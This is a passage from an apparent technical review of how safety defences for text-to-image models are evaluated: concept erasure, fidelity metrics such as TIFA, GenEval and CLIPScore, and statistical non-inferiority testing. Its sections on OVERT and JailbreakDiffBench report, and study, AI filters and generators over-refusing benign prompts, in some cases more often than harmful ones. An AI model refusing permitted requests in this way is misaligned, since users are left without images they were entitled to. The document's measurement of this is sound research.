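| SafeR-CLIP | text encoder | 35.1% | 22.4 | 32.31 | 60.7 | 39.5 |
| Safe-CLIP | text encoder | 38.1% | 22.3 | 33.40 | 60.1 | 39.1 |

The GenEval column covers only four of the six tasks. Yousaf and colleagues left out position and two-colour prompts because the base model almost always fails them. In Ghosh and colleagues' results, Stable Diffusion 1.4 passed 1% and 7% of the time on those tasks and scored 42% overall. Its average on the other four tasks was 60.5%, which is close to Yousaf and colleagues' figure for the base model.

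DES (Distorting Embedding Space) is the most revealing case because its original results looked good. In *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, Ahn and Jung (2025) retrain the text encoder on 6,911 pairs of sexual and safe captions. For each sexual caption, they find the least similar safe caption and subtract the direction of the word "nudity" from that safe caption's vector. They train the encoder to map the sexual caption to the resulting vector and to keep the vectors of safe captions unchanged. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, CLIPScore fell from 26.46 to 25.52 and FID improved from 16.57 to 15.44. Ahn and Jung call both results comparable to the original model's.

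Yousaf and colleagues found almost the same changes in CLIPScore and FID on version 1.4. But DES also lowered TIFA from 76.3 to 71.6, and the share of food questions answered correctly fell from 84.1% to 71.1%. DES trains the model not to draw nudity, so a drop on food questions is unexpected, but at about 118 of the 911 questions it is far too large to be chance.

Scores for the smaller categories are less reliable. RECE appears to improve shape from 58.0% to 66.7%, but that is only six more correct answers out of 69. A tester who looks only at the overall TIFA score could also miss a large loss in a small category. If every question counted equally, the 13-point loss on food would lower TIFA by less than half a point, because food makes up only 3.5% of the questions.

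#### Points and percentages

The paper gives DES's losses as 6.2% overall and 13.0% on food. The first figure is relative to the base model's score, while the second is in percentage points. Here are both units for DES and for MACE (Mass Concept Erasure), which edits weights in the U-Net:

| Measure | DES, points lost | DES, relative loss | MACE, points lost | MACE, relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
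| CLIPScore | 1.0 | 4% | 2.7 | 10% |
| TIFA | 4.7 | 6% | 13.7 | 18% |
| TIFA, food only | 13.0 | 15% | 29.2 | 35% |
| GenEval, four tasks | 4.1 | 7% | 24.6 | 40% |

According to the abstract, SAGE also improves TIFA by 5.0% over earlier work. SAGE scores 3.8 points higher than DES, a relative gain of 5.3%. The 5.0% seems to be the difference between DES's relative loss of 6.2% and SAGE's relative loss of 1.2%.

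MACE loses 10% on CLIPScore and 40% on GenEval. This gap exaggerates how insensitive CLIPScore is, because even unrecognisable images can score about 16.5. Measured from 16.5 rather than from zero, MACE's CLIPScore loss would be 27%.

### Whether CLIPScore missed the damage

Yousaf and colleagues argue that CLIPScore and FID are too coarse to detect these failures and so create an illusion of high utility. The DES result supports this argument for FID, which improved while fidelity got worse, but their own results point to a different explanation for CLIPScore.

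CLIPScore puts the ten models in the same order as TIFA, except that SLD and DES tie. The correlation between the two columns is 0.97, and each point of CLIPScore corresponds to about four points of TIFA, so DES's one-point drop in CLIPScore would have predicted most of its 4.7-point drop in TIFA. Ahn and Jung's original results included the CLIPScore drop, but a fall from 26.46 to 25.52 looks small to anyone who doesn't know how narrow the scale is.

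CLIPScore doesn't show what kind of content a model has lost. SLD and DES both score 25.5, but accuracy on the food questions is 82.3% for SLD and 71.1% for DES. MACE and AdvUnlearn differ by only 0.1 on CLIPScore but by 18 points on GenEval. Much of the high correlation comes from the wide range of models, from nearly undamaged to badly damaged, so it doesn't show that CLIPScore can separate two similar defences.

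Yousaf and colleagues tried to test the insensitivity directly by calculating CLIPScore for DES's images in each TIFA category. It was about 0.30 in every category, even though the TIFA losses ranged from 1 to 13 points. But this compares the level of CLIPScore with the change in TIFA. If the base model had scored 0.33 on food prompts and 0.31 on location prompts, DES's 0.30 on both would mean that CLIPScore had fallen more on food, where the TIFA loss was larger. Checking this requires the base model's CLIPScore in each category, but the paper gives only DES's.

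In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) independently tested 16 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID missed most of the damage done by AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder against adversarial prompts. FID rose only from 17.87 to 18.48, but the method's average on T2I-CompBench++, a test of prompts that combine objects, colours and positions, fell by 37%. On harmless prompts close to the erased concept, its CLIPScore dropped from 24.7 to 18.9 on the 100-point scale.

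### When the detailed tests disagree

TIFA and GenEval sometimes give different results. For STEREO, accuracy on TIFA's counting questions fell only slightly, from 63.6% to 61.9%, but the pass rate on GenEval's counting prompts fell from 36.9% to 20.9%.

The detector may be part of the reason. Ghosh and colleagues found that it does worse on simple artistic images than on photographs, and Yousaf and colleagues describe some of STEREO's pictures as stylistically distorted. If a defence makes images look less like photographs, the detector could miss vases that a person would count. STEREO's score on GenEval's easiest task, drawing one object, also fell from 98.1% to 88.4%. That drop could equally come from detector errors or from STEREO drawing some objects badly, and only a person looking at the failed images could tell.

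How much colour accuracy AdvUnlearn loses depends heavily on the prompts. Its colour score fell only from 73.4% to 72.9% on GenEval, but from 0.37 to 0.19 in the same team's run of T2I-CompBench++. GenEval's colour prompts contain one object, while those in T2I-CompBench++ usually contain two in different colours, as in "a green banana and a brown dog". Komaei Koma and colleagues noticed that AdvUnlearn often leaves out the first object in such prompts, so the image can't show that object in the right colour.

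The size of a loss can also depend on who runs the test. On the four GenEval tasks that both teams used, AdvUnlearn lost 10% in Komaei Koma and colleagues' results and 11% in Yousaf and colleagues'. For MACE, the losses were 15% and 40.5%. The base model drew two requested objects about 35% of the time in both studies, but MACE did so 24% of the time in one and 9% in the other. The teams probably tested differently trained versions of MACE or used different settings. Both found that MACE damages benign images, but the 40.5% loss shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the method.

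Not every erasure method causes this kind of damage. In tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues, ACE removed nudity from 99.5% of the images for 200 I2P prompts, with no average loss on T2I-CompBench++ and a slight gain on GenEval. They nevertheless conclude that effective removal consistently harms a model's ability to combine objects and attributes. They didn't test ACE with adversarial prompts, where it might do worse.

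### Contraction and reordering of prompt vectors

Yousaf and colleagues looked to the text encoder to explain why training against nudity would damage pictures of food. In the base model, the vector for "three golden retrievers" is close to the one for "three dogs", a little further from "two golden retrievers" and a long way from "cat". The U-Net learned to generate images from vectors arranged this way. If retraining pushes the vectors together or changes which ones are neighbours, the U-Net may generate something slightly different from the request.

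They measure the crowding with a quantity called spread. Scale the vector z of each of B benign prompts to length 1, and let z̄ be their average. Then:

S = (1/B) Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

spread ratio = S(defended) / S(base)

With two prompts, S equals (1 − cosine)/2. If their cosine similarity rises from 0.20 to 0.36 after retraining, S falls from 0.40 to 0.32, a spread ratio of 0.80. Over the whole set of TIFA prompts, DES's ratio is also 0.80 and AdvUnlearn's is about 0.71.

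The other measure, neighbour overlap, compares each prompt's five nearest neighbours in the base encoder with its five nearest in the retrained one. It is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Three shared neighbours give an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43, and four give 4/6, or 0.67. DES averages 0.52, between these two values.

DES's training is supposed to prevent this by keeping the vector of each safe caption close to where it started, but it treats the captions one at a time. If two vectors 10 degrees apart each move 4 degrees towards the other, both still have a cosine similarity of 0.998 with their original positions, so the training barely penalises the change. But the vectors are now only 2 degrees apart, and the encoder has lost most of the distinction between the two prompts.

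Within DES, the categories with the lowest spread ratios had the largest TIFA losses (correlation −0.86), and the same was true of neighbour overlap (−0.90). Food had the lowest spread ratio, at 0.68. These correlations rest on eleven categories, one of which has only 69 questions, and food is far enough from the others to influence the result strongly. Heavier retraining could also explain the correlations, because it would move the vectors more and might damage the images in other ways.

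This explanation doesn't account for MACE's result. MACE doesn't change the text encoder, so its spread ratio is 1 by definition, but it lost 29 points on food, more than twice as many as DES. Something other than crowded prompt vectors must have caused that loss. Yousaf and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't apply to methods that change only the U-Net. The explanation may still be right about encoders, but food prompts seem to be fragile for some additional reason that nobody has identified.

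### SAGE as a test of the explanation

A better way to test a proposed cause is to intervene on it. SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization) is DES with two more penalties during training. The first applies whenever the spread drops below the base model's. The second is 1 minus the correlation between the similarities of neighbouring prompts before and after retraining, so it grows as the neighbourhoods change. Yousaf and colleagues tried the penalties separately and together:

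| Training | Average ASR | CLIPScore | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1.0% | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| DES + spread penalty | 1.1% | 26.2 | 74.5 |
| DES + neighbour penalty | 1.7% | 26.2 | 76.0 |
| SAGE (both) | 1.2% | 26.4 | 75.4 |

Each penalty recovered more than half of DES's loss, and with both, the food score rose from 71.1% to 83.5%, nearly the base model's 84.1%. This is much stronger evidence than the correlations, because the training data and the rest of the method stayed the same. It isn't conclusive, since both penalties also discourage changes to the encoder in general. A useful control would be to strengthen DES's existing penalty for moving safe captions. If that recovered as much of the loss, spread and neighbours might not matter in themselves.

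The neighbour penalty alone has the highest TIFA score. The team preferred the combination, which has a slightly lower ASR and a higher CLIPScore, although they criticise CLIPScore as a measure. The 0.6-point difference in TIFA may well be noise.

Preserving the old neighbourhoods can also bring back content the defence removed. In a smaller test with the simplest form of the neighbour penalty, the average ASR was 4.3%, and Ring-A-Bell's was 14.0%. The final form, which adds the vector for "nudity" to each prompt's vector before comparing neighbours, lowered the average to 1.1%.

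SAGE's low ASR may be partly luck. The neighbour penalty depends on how many neighbours it uses, and the researchers chose 15 after trying seven values on prompts sampled from the same sets they used for the final evaluation. The average ASR was 3.8% with 5 neighbours and 3.3% with 20. There is no obvious reason why 15 should be so much better than the values on either side, so the rate on new prompts could easily be closer to 3%. That would still be far below the base model's 67.6%.

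SAGE also did less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where TIFA fell from 79.1 to 75.7 and the average ASR was 12.2%. Yousaf and colleagues didn't report DES on that version, so it is unclear how much the penalties helped there. Because they have an interest in SAGE doing well, an independent test would be more useful than further comparisons of their own.

The losses were larger on long prompts. GPT-4o scored images generated from 100 benign prompts in the DPG-Bench benchmark, which averaged 66 words. The base model got 56.1, SAGE 53.0, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0. DES lost 11.6 points, compared with 4.7 on TIFA, whose prompts average about ten words. Many of the long prompts probably exceed Stable Diffusion's 75-token limit, which would help explain the base model's low score but not the gap between it and DES.

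### The answering model and an old generator

For TIFA, Yousaf and colleagues replaced the original answering model with a newer one, which they call Qwen-3-32B. The technical report they cite describes language models that can't process images, so they presumably used a related vision model. They don't report the new model's error rate.

If the answering model makes mistakes at the same rates on both sets of images, it makes the loss look smaller, just as a poor judge shrinks the measured change in ASR. But the loss could look too large if a defence changed the style of the images and made them harder to interpret. Repeating the questions with a second answering model is an easy way to check for such errors. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on improving image generators, reports its question-based results with two models from different developers.

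That paper also estimates the noise from generating one image per prompt, as Yousaf and colleagues did for TIFA. The standard deviation of its overall score was about 1.3 points for one generator and 2.4 for another, and averaging four images per prompt roughly halved it. These figures don't transfer directly to TIFA, which uses a different set of prompts. Random variation between seeds could explain SAGE's 0.6-point lead over RECE, but it is unlikely to explain DES's loss, because DES's score fell in all eleven categories.

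GenEval's detector has become a bigger problem as generators have improved. *EPIC* (2026) presents a method for making generators follow complex prompts more closely. GenEval failed 227 of its images, but when the researchers rechecked those with GPT-5.5, it marked 190 as correct. GPT-5.5 may be too lenient, and the check didn't cover images that GenEval had wrongly passed. *DynEval* (2026) also shows cases where GenEval's detector and TIFA's scoring go wrong, though its purpose is to promote a competing test. Detector errors matter less with Stable Diffusion 1.4, because it makes so many real mistakes that these probably account for most of its failures.

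But a generator that makes so many mistakes also has fewer abilities that a defence can damage. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports a GenEval score of 89% for GPT-Image-2, OpenAI's commercial model, with at least 77% on every task. Yousaf and colleagues had to drop two of the tasks because Stable Diffusion 1.4 could hardly do them even without a defence. A defence could also ruin those two abilities in a generator like GPT-Image-2, and tests on the older model would not have shown it.

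## Which benign prompts are tested, and how refusals are counted

A fidelity score covers only the prompts that the tester chose, and most papers on defences use COCO captions. A caption about a bus beside a tall building is so unlike a request for nudity or violence that even an imprecise defence may not interfere with it. Other users need borderline benign prompts, which the policy allows but which resemble requests that it forbids. A medical illustrator may want an open wound, an art teacher a nude in the style of Titian, and a newspaper the scene of a bombing. Even prompts for shop mannequins or chopped tomatoes can be borderline, because the pictures look a little like naked bodies or blood.

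A few borderline prompts in a large test set hardly affect the average. Suppose a base model gets 80% of 1,000 prompts right, and a defence ruins every image for the ten borderline ones. The score drops to about 79.2%, which a tester could easily put down to chance, even though those ten prompts may be the only ones that matter to the medical illustrator.

AdvUnlearn, for example, lost 2.6 points of CLIPScore on COCO captions in Yousaf and colleagues' test, but 5.8 points on harmless prompts close to the erased concept in Komaei Koma and colleagues' test. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, and closeness isn't the only factor, since DES did the most damage to food prompts. But a tester who used only COCO captions would probably have underestimated the damage.

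### Neighbours of an erased concept

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of closeness directly. The researchers erased everyday objects instead of harmful content so that software could easily check the images. Each prompt names an object and up to three attributes (size, colour and material), as in "a small red wooden car". Each attribute can take one of three values or be absent, which gives 4 · 4 · 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 for all 79 objects.

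If a developer erases "car", then "red car" should disappear too, while "bus" and everything else should survive. Saha and colleagues applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four images per prompt. They also ran a second test with two objects in each prompt, which checked whether an attribute of the erased object ended up on the other one. These are the results with CLIP as the classifier:

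| Model | Concept that should survive appears | Attribute appears on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 54.9% | 60.0% |
| ESD | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| SPM | 53.3% | 61.1% |

Three question-answering models gave results within about three points of these, so the choice of classifier doesn't explain the losses. The losses were largest for concepts close to the erased one, whether the researchers measured closeness by the similarity of CLIP's text vectors or by the number of words that differed. In one example, they erased "blue couch" with four of the methods, and none of the edited models could draw a blue chair.

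The averages are much worse than those from tests of nudity erasure. RECE lost 35 points here but only 1.5 points on TIFA in Yousaf and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that many of these prompts are close to whatever the researchers erased, because they reuse the same few colours, sizes and materials. Some also describe odd things, such as wooden animals. So the 35-point loss probably doesn't apply to a model with nudity erased. The tendency for damage to increase as prompts get closer to the erased concept is more likely to carry over.

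The second column of results covers prompts such as "a blue couch and a potted plant". With "couch" erased, one edited model drew two blue potted plants. The base model already put the attribute on the wrong object 35% of the time, and erasure added 17 to 26 percentage points. The image would pass a test that checked only for a potted plant. Similarly, if a request mixed permitted and forbidden elements, such as a bloody knife beside a white plate, an erasure method might remove the knife and leave a red plate.

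#### Nudity and the rest of the body

Chen and colleagues looked for damage close to nudity itself by checking whether erasure methods also removed other body parts. For each group of body parts, they compared the number that NudeNet detected before and after erasure:

erasure proportion = (detections before − detections after) / detections before

Chen and colleagues then subtracted the percentage fall in detections of feet, armpits and bellies from the percentage fall for genitals, breasts and buttocks. They call the result the genital ratio difference, and a higher value means that the method is more selective. For example, if detections of genitals, breasts and buttocks fall from 200 to 20 (90%) and detections of feet, armpits and bellies fall from 200 to 60 (70%), the difference is 20 points.

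None of the 13 methods and settings removed the parts it was meant to remove much more thoroughly than it removed feet, armpits and bellies. SLD's medium setting had the largest difference, at 12.0 points, followed by ESD-x, a version of ESD, at 10.3 and AdvUnlearn at 10.1. The difference for MACE was 3.5. For SalUn, which learns from unsafe images, it was −6.4, so SalUn removed feet, armpits and bellies more thoroughly than its intended targets. Chen and colleagues suggest that SalUn's training taught the model to associate the whole human body with nudity.

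The difference is hard to interpret by itself, because it is zero both for a method that removes nothing and for one that removes every body from every picture. ESD-u, another version of ESD, had a difference of −0.3 and the best FID of all 13 on COCO captions. But it removed only 5% of the unsafe images in the main test, so it may have changed the model very little.

The test also needs prompts that produce nudity, so that the defence has something to remove. A defence that puts a dress on a naked figure also hides the belly, which few people would call damage. Benign prompts for swimmers and runners would better test whether a model can still draw ordinary bare skin.

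### Chopped tomatoes and mannequins

Benign prompts that resemble harmful ones are also called hard negatives. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, had ChatGPT write five that resemble violence, such as a person chopping tomatoes, and five that resemble nudity, such as a mannequin. They used these to test their own defence, AEGIS, which changes the model's internal calculations during generation when these seem to be heading towards harmful content. The table shows some of their CLIPScores for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

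| Defence | Prompts resembling nudity | Prompts resembling violence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.12 | 33.26 |
| AEGIS | 35.32 | 34.77 |
| UCE | 33.40 | 31.79 |
| SLD, strong | 32.90 | 30.72 |
| SAFREE | 32.56 | 30.56 |
| Receler | 31.36 | 31.90 |
| CAD | 30.73 | 31.92 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that AEGIS preserves the meaning of these prompts better than the other defences do. But AEGIS scores 2.2 and 1.5 points higher than the undefended model. A defence that left benign images unchanged would score about the same as the undefended model, so preservation can't explain the increase. Either AEGIS changed the images in a way that happens to raise their CLIP scores, or the difference is due to chance.

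With only five prompts, chance is a plausible explanation. If scores vary by about 3 points from prompt to prompt, the average of five has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Comparing the same prompts with and without the defence would reduce this error, but the published averages don't show how much each prompt changed.

CLIPScore may also fail to detect the damage. The paper names UCE and CAD as methods that often spoil these images, but UCE's score on the nudity set is slightly higher than the base model's. The damage may have been mostly in the violence set, where UCE scored 1.5 points below the base model. Checking whether the tomatoes, the knife and the person all appear in the picture would be more informative than another CLIPScore.

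A defence that does nothing would also do well on hard negatives. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the other methods kept these images intact partly because they failed to stop the attacks. The test is a good idea, but it needs hundreds of prompts, preferably written by people who didn't develop the defence.

### OVERT's test of refusals

These tests check finished pictures for damage, but commercial generators often return no picture. Blocking a benign prompt is called over-refusal. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures it with 4,600 benign prompts in nine categories, including privacy, copyright, self-harm and violence.

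Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, turned harmless questions that language models tend to refuse into requests for images. For violence and discrimination, where the original questions were too mild or too silly, Gemini wrote new prompts. The resulting prompts include a bloody dagger in a stage production of Macbeth, the visiting hours of Buckingham Palace, and a school nurse offering pamphlets on safe sex.

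Gemini also rewrote a sample of the benign prompts into harmful ones, of which 1,785 remained after filtering. For example, a prompt for the dagger from Macbeth became one for a dagger beside a body at a real crime scene. The two versions share much of their wording, so a filter that reacts mainly to individual words should have trouble telling them apart.

Cheng and colleagues tested generators from 2023 and 2024 on the harmful prompts and on 1,800 of the benign ones, so these figures don't describe current products:

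| System | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, ChatGPT website | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL-E 3, API | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The averages hide large differences between categories. FLUX1.1-Pro refused 86.5% of the benign violence prompts, while the DALL-E 3 API (OpenAI's interface for software developers) refused 15%. For public information about organisations, such as the palace's visiting hours, the DALL-E 3 website refused 91% and FLUX1.1-Pro refused 3%. FLUX1.1-Pro would have seemed far more likely to refuse benign prompts than the DALL-E 3 website in a test limited to violence, but far less likely in one limited to public information.

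DALL-E 3 also refused nearly three times as many benign prompts on the website as through the API. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied stricter filters on the website because it serves the general public. A refusal rate therefore depends on the product's settings as well as the generator.

Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between refusing benign prompts and responding safely to harmful ones, across models and groups of categories. They call this a fundamental trade-off, but refusing more benign prompts doesn't always come with more safety. The DALL-E 3 API refused fewer benign prompts and more harmful ones than either Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1-Pro.

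For illegal activities, FLUX1.1-Pro refused a higher share of benign prompts (72.5%) than harmful ones (58.4%). The DALL-E 3 website also did (74% and 67%), but it was tested on only 100 prompts of each kind, so that difference could be chance. One refused benign prompt described a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes. Its harmful counterpart, which described real smugglers around a map, was not refused.

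#### Prompts chosen because they cause refusals

Cheng and colleagues deliberately looked for benign prompts that were likely to be refused. They submitted each candidate eight times to Chameleon-7B, an open model from Meta, and kept the prompts that it refused often enough. These prompts are much more likely to cause a refusal than an ordinary request for a picture of a dog, so the website's refusal rate of 51.7% doesn't mean that it turned away half of its legitimate users.

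The required number of refusals also varied by category, from one in eight tries for sexual content to all eight for illegal activities. This may partly explain the high refusal rates for illegal activities, so the categories can't be ranked fairly by refusal rate.

Two other choices affect the figures. Cheng and colleagues set FLUX1.1-Pro's safety tolerance to its lowest level, which presumably makes its filter as strict as possible. Because DALL-E 3 normally rewrites prompts, they also began every prompt to it with a sentence telling it not to add detail. Ordinary users wouldn't include that sentence, so their refusal rates could be higher or lower.

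### Filters on ordinary user prompts

JailbreakDiffBench takes its benign set from ordinary user prompts in DiffusionDB, with only an incidental share of borderline requests. GPT-4o still flagged 54.8% of these prompts, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini, with worked examples in its instructions, flagged 6.7%.

The prompting explains only part of this gap. Jin and colleagues tested both models with and without examples:

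| Filter | Benign prompts flagged | Prohibited prompts flagged | Copyright prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.8% | 90.8% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 28.7% | 86.7% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8% | 84.0% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 6.7% | 76.6% | 34.2% |

Adding examples roughly halved each model's false positive rate. GPT-4o flagged about four times as many benign prompts as GPT-4o-mini, with or without examples. The difference between 54.8% and 6.7% therefore reflects both the examples and the choice of model.

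The last column suggests a possible reason for GPT-4o's high rate. A strict reading of a ban on copyright infringement could cover many of the DiffusionDB prompts that name artists. Across the four filters, those that catch more copyright prompts also flag more benign ones, and copyright detection varies much more than overall detection. GPT-4o may therefore have consistently applied a broader rule than the annotators had in mind. A breakdown of the flagged benign prompts by category would settle this, but Jin and colleagues don't give one.

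Even a false positive rate of 6.7% can be a nuisance when most requests are benign. If 100 of 10,000 requests were prohibited, GPT-4o-mini with examples would catch about 77 of them but would also block about 660 of the 9,900 benign ones, so about nine out of ten blocked requests would be benign.

### Refusals that disappear from the average

An alignment score needs an image, so a blocked prompt usually drops out of the calculation. Suppose GPT-4o-mini with examples filters 1,000 benign prompts and blocks 67. The generator draws the other 933, and 80% of those pictures are correct. The score over delivered images is 80%, the same as it might be without a filter. But only 746 of the 1,000 users got what they asked for:

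share of users served = (1 − refusal rate) · share of delivered images that are correct

= 0.933 · 0.80 = 74.6%

With GPT-4o's false positive rate of 54.8%, the score would still be 80%, but the share of users served would be only 36%.

A filter can even raise the score without improving any images, if it blocks prompts that the generator often gets wrong. Suppose 900 prompts are easy and the base model gets 82% of them right, while 100 are borderline and it gets 60% right. Its overall score is 79.8%. If the filter blocks 67 of the borderline prompts, the score over delivered images rises to 81.2%, but the share of all prompts that produce a correct image falls to 75.8%.

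One solution is to count every refusal as zero, which gives the 74.6% directly. This makes sense for measures that report the share of correct answers or correct images, such as TIFA and GenEval. For CLIPScore, zero is an arbitrary penalty, because even images with no recognisable content can score about 16.5. If the delivered images average 26.5, counting 67 refusals as zero lowers the average by 1.8 points, and counting them as 16.5 lowers it by 0.7. The one-point loss that DES caused falls between these two figures, so the choice of penalty could decide which defence looks better.

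Even when zero is the right score for a refusal, a combined score doesn't show whether a defence refused prompts or produced wrong images. A defence that refuses nobody and gets 74.6% of images right has the same score as the filter in the example. The difference matters because a refused user knows something went wrong and can reword the request, while a user who gets a picture with the wrong number of vases may not notice until later.

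Results are more informative when they list refusals separately, next to a fidelity score for the prompts that were not refused. The base model should be scored on those same prompts. In the example with 100 borderline prompts, both models would then score 81.2%, showing that all of the loss came from refusals. The combined score is still useful as a third figure, especially for comparing a filter with an erasure method that never refuses.

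Rewriting benign prompts can reduce refusals but change what the prompts ask for. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini rewrite benign prompts from two categories to make refusals less likely, and checked by hand whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. In the illegal activities category, refusals on the DALL-E 3 website fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewrites kept the meaning. At most 44% of the requests could therefore produce the image the user wanted, even though 97% produced an image.

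For sexual content, Imagen 3's refusals fell from 68% to 50.5% after the prompts were rewritten, and 66.2% of the rewrites kept the meaning. If the filter was equally likely to refuse faithful and unfaithful rewrites, about 33% of users would get a picture that matched their original request. Without rewriting, 32% got a picture of any kind, so rewriting would have helped very few users.

#### What counts as a refusal

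Testers also have to recognise refusals, which take different forms. Cheng and colleagues counted as refusals an error message from Imagen 3 or the DALL-E 3 API, certain words in the website's reply, and a black image from FLUX1.1-Pro. If the software treats a black image as an ordinary picture, the refusal rate will be too low and the fidelity score will drop instead. Testers could also mistake a server fault for a refusal, which would make the rate too high. Resubmitting the failed prompts would catch many of these mistakes.

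### Who decides that a prompt is benign

In OVERT, Gemini labelled prompts as benign or harmful, and the paper's first two authors checked 100 per category. Of the 68 self-harm prompts in the check that Gemini had labelled benign, they considered five harmful. The benchmark would count refusals of those five as errors, even though the two authors would consider refusing correct. For copyright, Gemini rejected 18 of the 88 prompts that the two authors considered benign, so the final set may lack some of the borderline requests that would have been most useful to test.

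More careful labelling would fix such mistakes, but not disagreements about policy. Cheng and colleagues treat the use of copyrighted characters in teaching as fair, and crime in a video game as harmless fiction. A company whose users include children might forbid both, so the researchers show how to generate new benign prompts for a stricter policy. When they allowed only works by dead authors, the new prompts featured Hamlet, Mozart and Van Gogh. When they ruled out blood and broken bodies, one violent scene became a plush dinosaur stomping on a cardboard castle.

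A refusal can mean that a filter misapplied its own policy or that the policy is stricter than the tester's. The DALL-E 3 website may have refused 91% of the prompts about public information for either reason. A company can tell which reason applies by labelling the prompts according to its own policy before the test. Outside testers usually can't, but they can publish their labels and reasons so readers can see which refusals are disputable.

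The same prompt can also have opposite labels in different tests. Jin and colleagues' annotators relabelled some I2P prompts as safe. Blocking one of these prompts counts as a success under the original labels and as a false positive under the new ones.

Image generators sometimes produce harmful images from benign prompts. Cheng and colleagues had three multimodal models judge Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's responses to benign prompts, and the majority vote was that 10.8% were harmful. An image filter that blocked one of these images would be working correctly, so counting the block as an ordinary false positive would attribute the generator's error to the filter. The block still belongs in the share of requests that failed, because the user gets no image.

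The judges' decisions also depend on whether they see the prompt. For the harmful prompts, they rated 19.5% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's responses safe when they saw both the prompt and the picture, and 70.7% when they saw only the picture. A drawing of people around a table of blueprints looks innocent to a judge who doesn't know that the prompt describes them planning an arson attack. A tester who wants to know whether a user got something harmful has to decide whether to judge the picture alone or together with the prompt.

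People will always disagree about some borderline prompts, and giving each prompt a single label hides this. Suppose five people label 100 prompts. They all agree that 70 are benign, and a narrow majority considers the other 30 benign. A filter that blocks 5 of the first group and 20 of the second has an over-refusal rate of 25%. It blocks 7% of the prompts that everyone accepts and 67% of the disputed ones, which a company could reasonably defend blocking.

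## Tolerance bands and how to show that a loss is small

Papers on defences often describe the loss on benign prompts in words. Ahn and Jung call DES's CLIPScore comparable to the original model's, *SafeGuider* (2025) makes the same claim for its own method, and Huang and colleagues describe AEGIS's scores on standard benign prompts as "stable". A reader can't tell from these words how large a loss would have been too large.

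A tolerance band sets the largest loss in benign performance that still counts as leaving content intact. The tester fixes this limit, called the margin, before running the test. The margin can be stated in points ("at most 3 points of TIFA") or relative to the base model ("at most 5% of its CLIPScore").

### Three claims that sound alike

"We found no significant difference" means that chance could plausibly explain the observed loss. "The loss was small" describes the loss on the tested prompts. "The loss is below 3 points" is a claim about all prompts of that kind, so it needs evidence that a loss of 3 points or more is unlikely.

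The less data a tester collects, the easier it is to find no significant difference. If a defence spoils two of ten images and improves none, the difference is far from significant, but a fifth of the images are worse. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns that a non-significant result may mean that two methods are equivalent or that the test was too small to tell them apart.

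A statistically significant difference can also be trivial. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang and Wan, 2025) compared generators on 1,000 COCO captions. With one seed, PixArt-Sigma's average VQAScore was about 1.2 points higher than SDXL's, a significant difference. But PixArt-Sigma scored higher on only 49% of the captions, and SDXL scored higher on 50%.

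### A non-inferiority test on 1,000 prompts

Testers can use a non-inferiority test to show that a loss is below a margin. Medical researchers use this test when a new treatment has some other advantage and is acceptable even if it is slightly less effective than the old one. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses it to check whether a machine-learning classifier still performs acceptably on a user's data.

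An ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no difference. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the loss is at least as large as the margin, so the developer has to provide evidence against that:

H₀: d ≥ Δ  H₁: d < Δ

Here d is the true loss and Δ is the margin. When Δ is zero, this becomes the usual one-sided test of whether the new method is better, as noted in *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017).

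Suppose a tester runs 1,000 benign prompts on both models and marks each image as right or wrong. Both models get 740 prompts right and both get 160 wrong. The defence breaks 60 images that the base model got right and repairs 40 that it got wrong. The base model therefore scores 80% and the defended model 78%:

loss = (60 − 40) / 1,000 = 2.0 points

standard error = √(60 + 40 − 20²/1,000) / 1,000 = 1.0 point

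upper bound = 2.0 + 1.645 · 1.0 = 3.6 points

The factor 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound, which would fall below the true loss in about 5% of such tests. The defence passes a 5-point band but fails a 3-point one. Failing the 3-point band means that the data can't rule out a true loss of more than 3 points. It doesn't show that the loss is that large.

The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired results, can be used to check the same data for a significant difference. It uses only the 100 prompts whose result changed and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 if breaking and repairing were equally likely. This probability is 5.7%, just above the usual 5% threshold, so the tester could truthfully report no significant difference. A common approximation of the same test gives 4.6%, which would make the difference significant.

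The next table keeps the proportions the same and changes only the number of prompts:

| Benign prompts | Broken | Repaired | p-value | Upper bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 4 | 0.75 | 7.2 points |
| 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 0.057 | 3.6 points |
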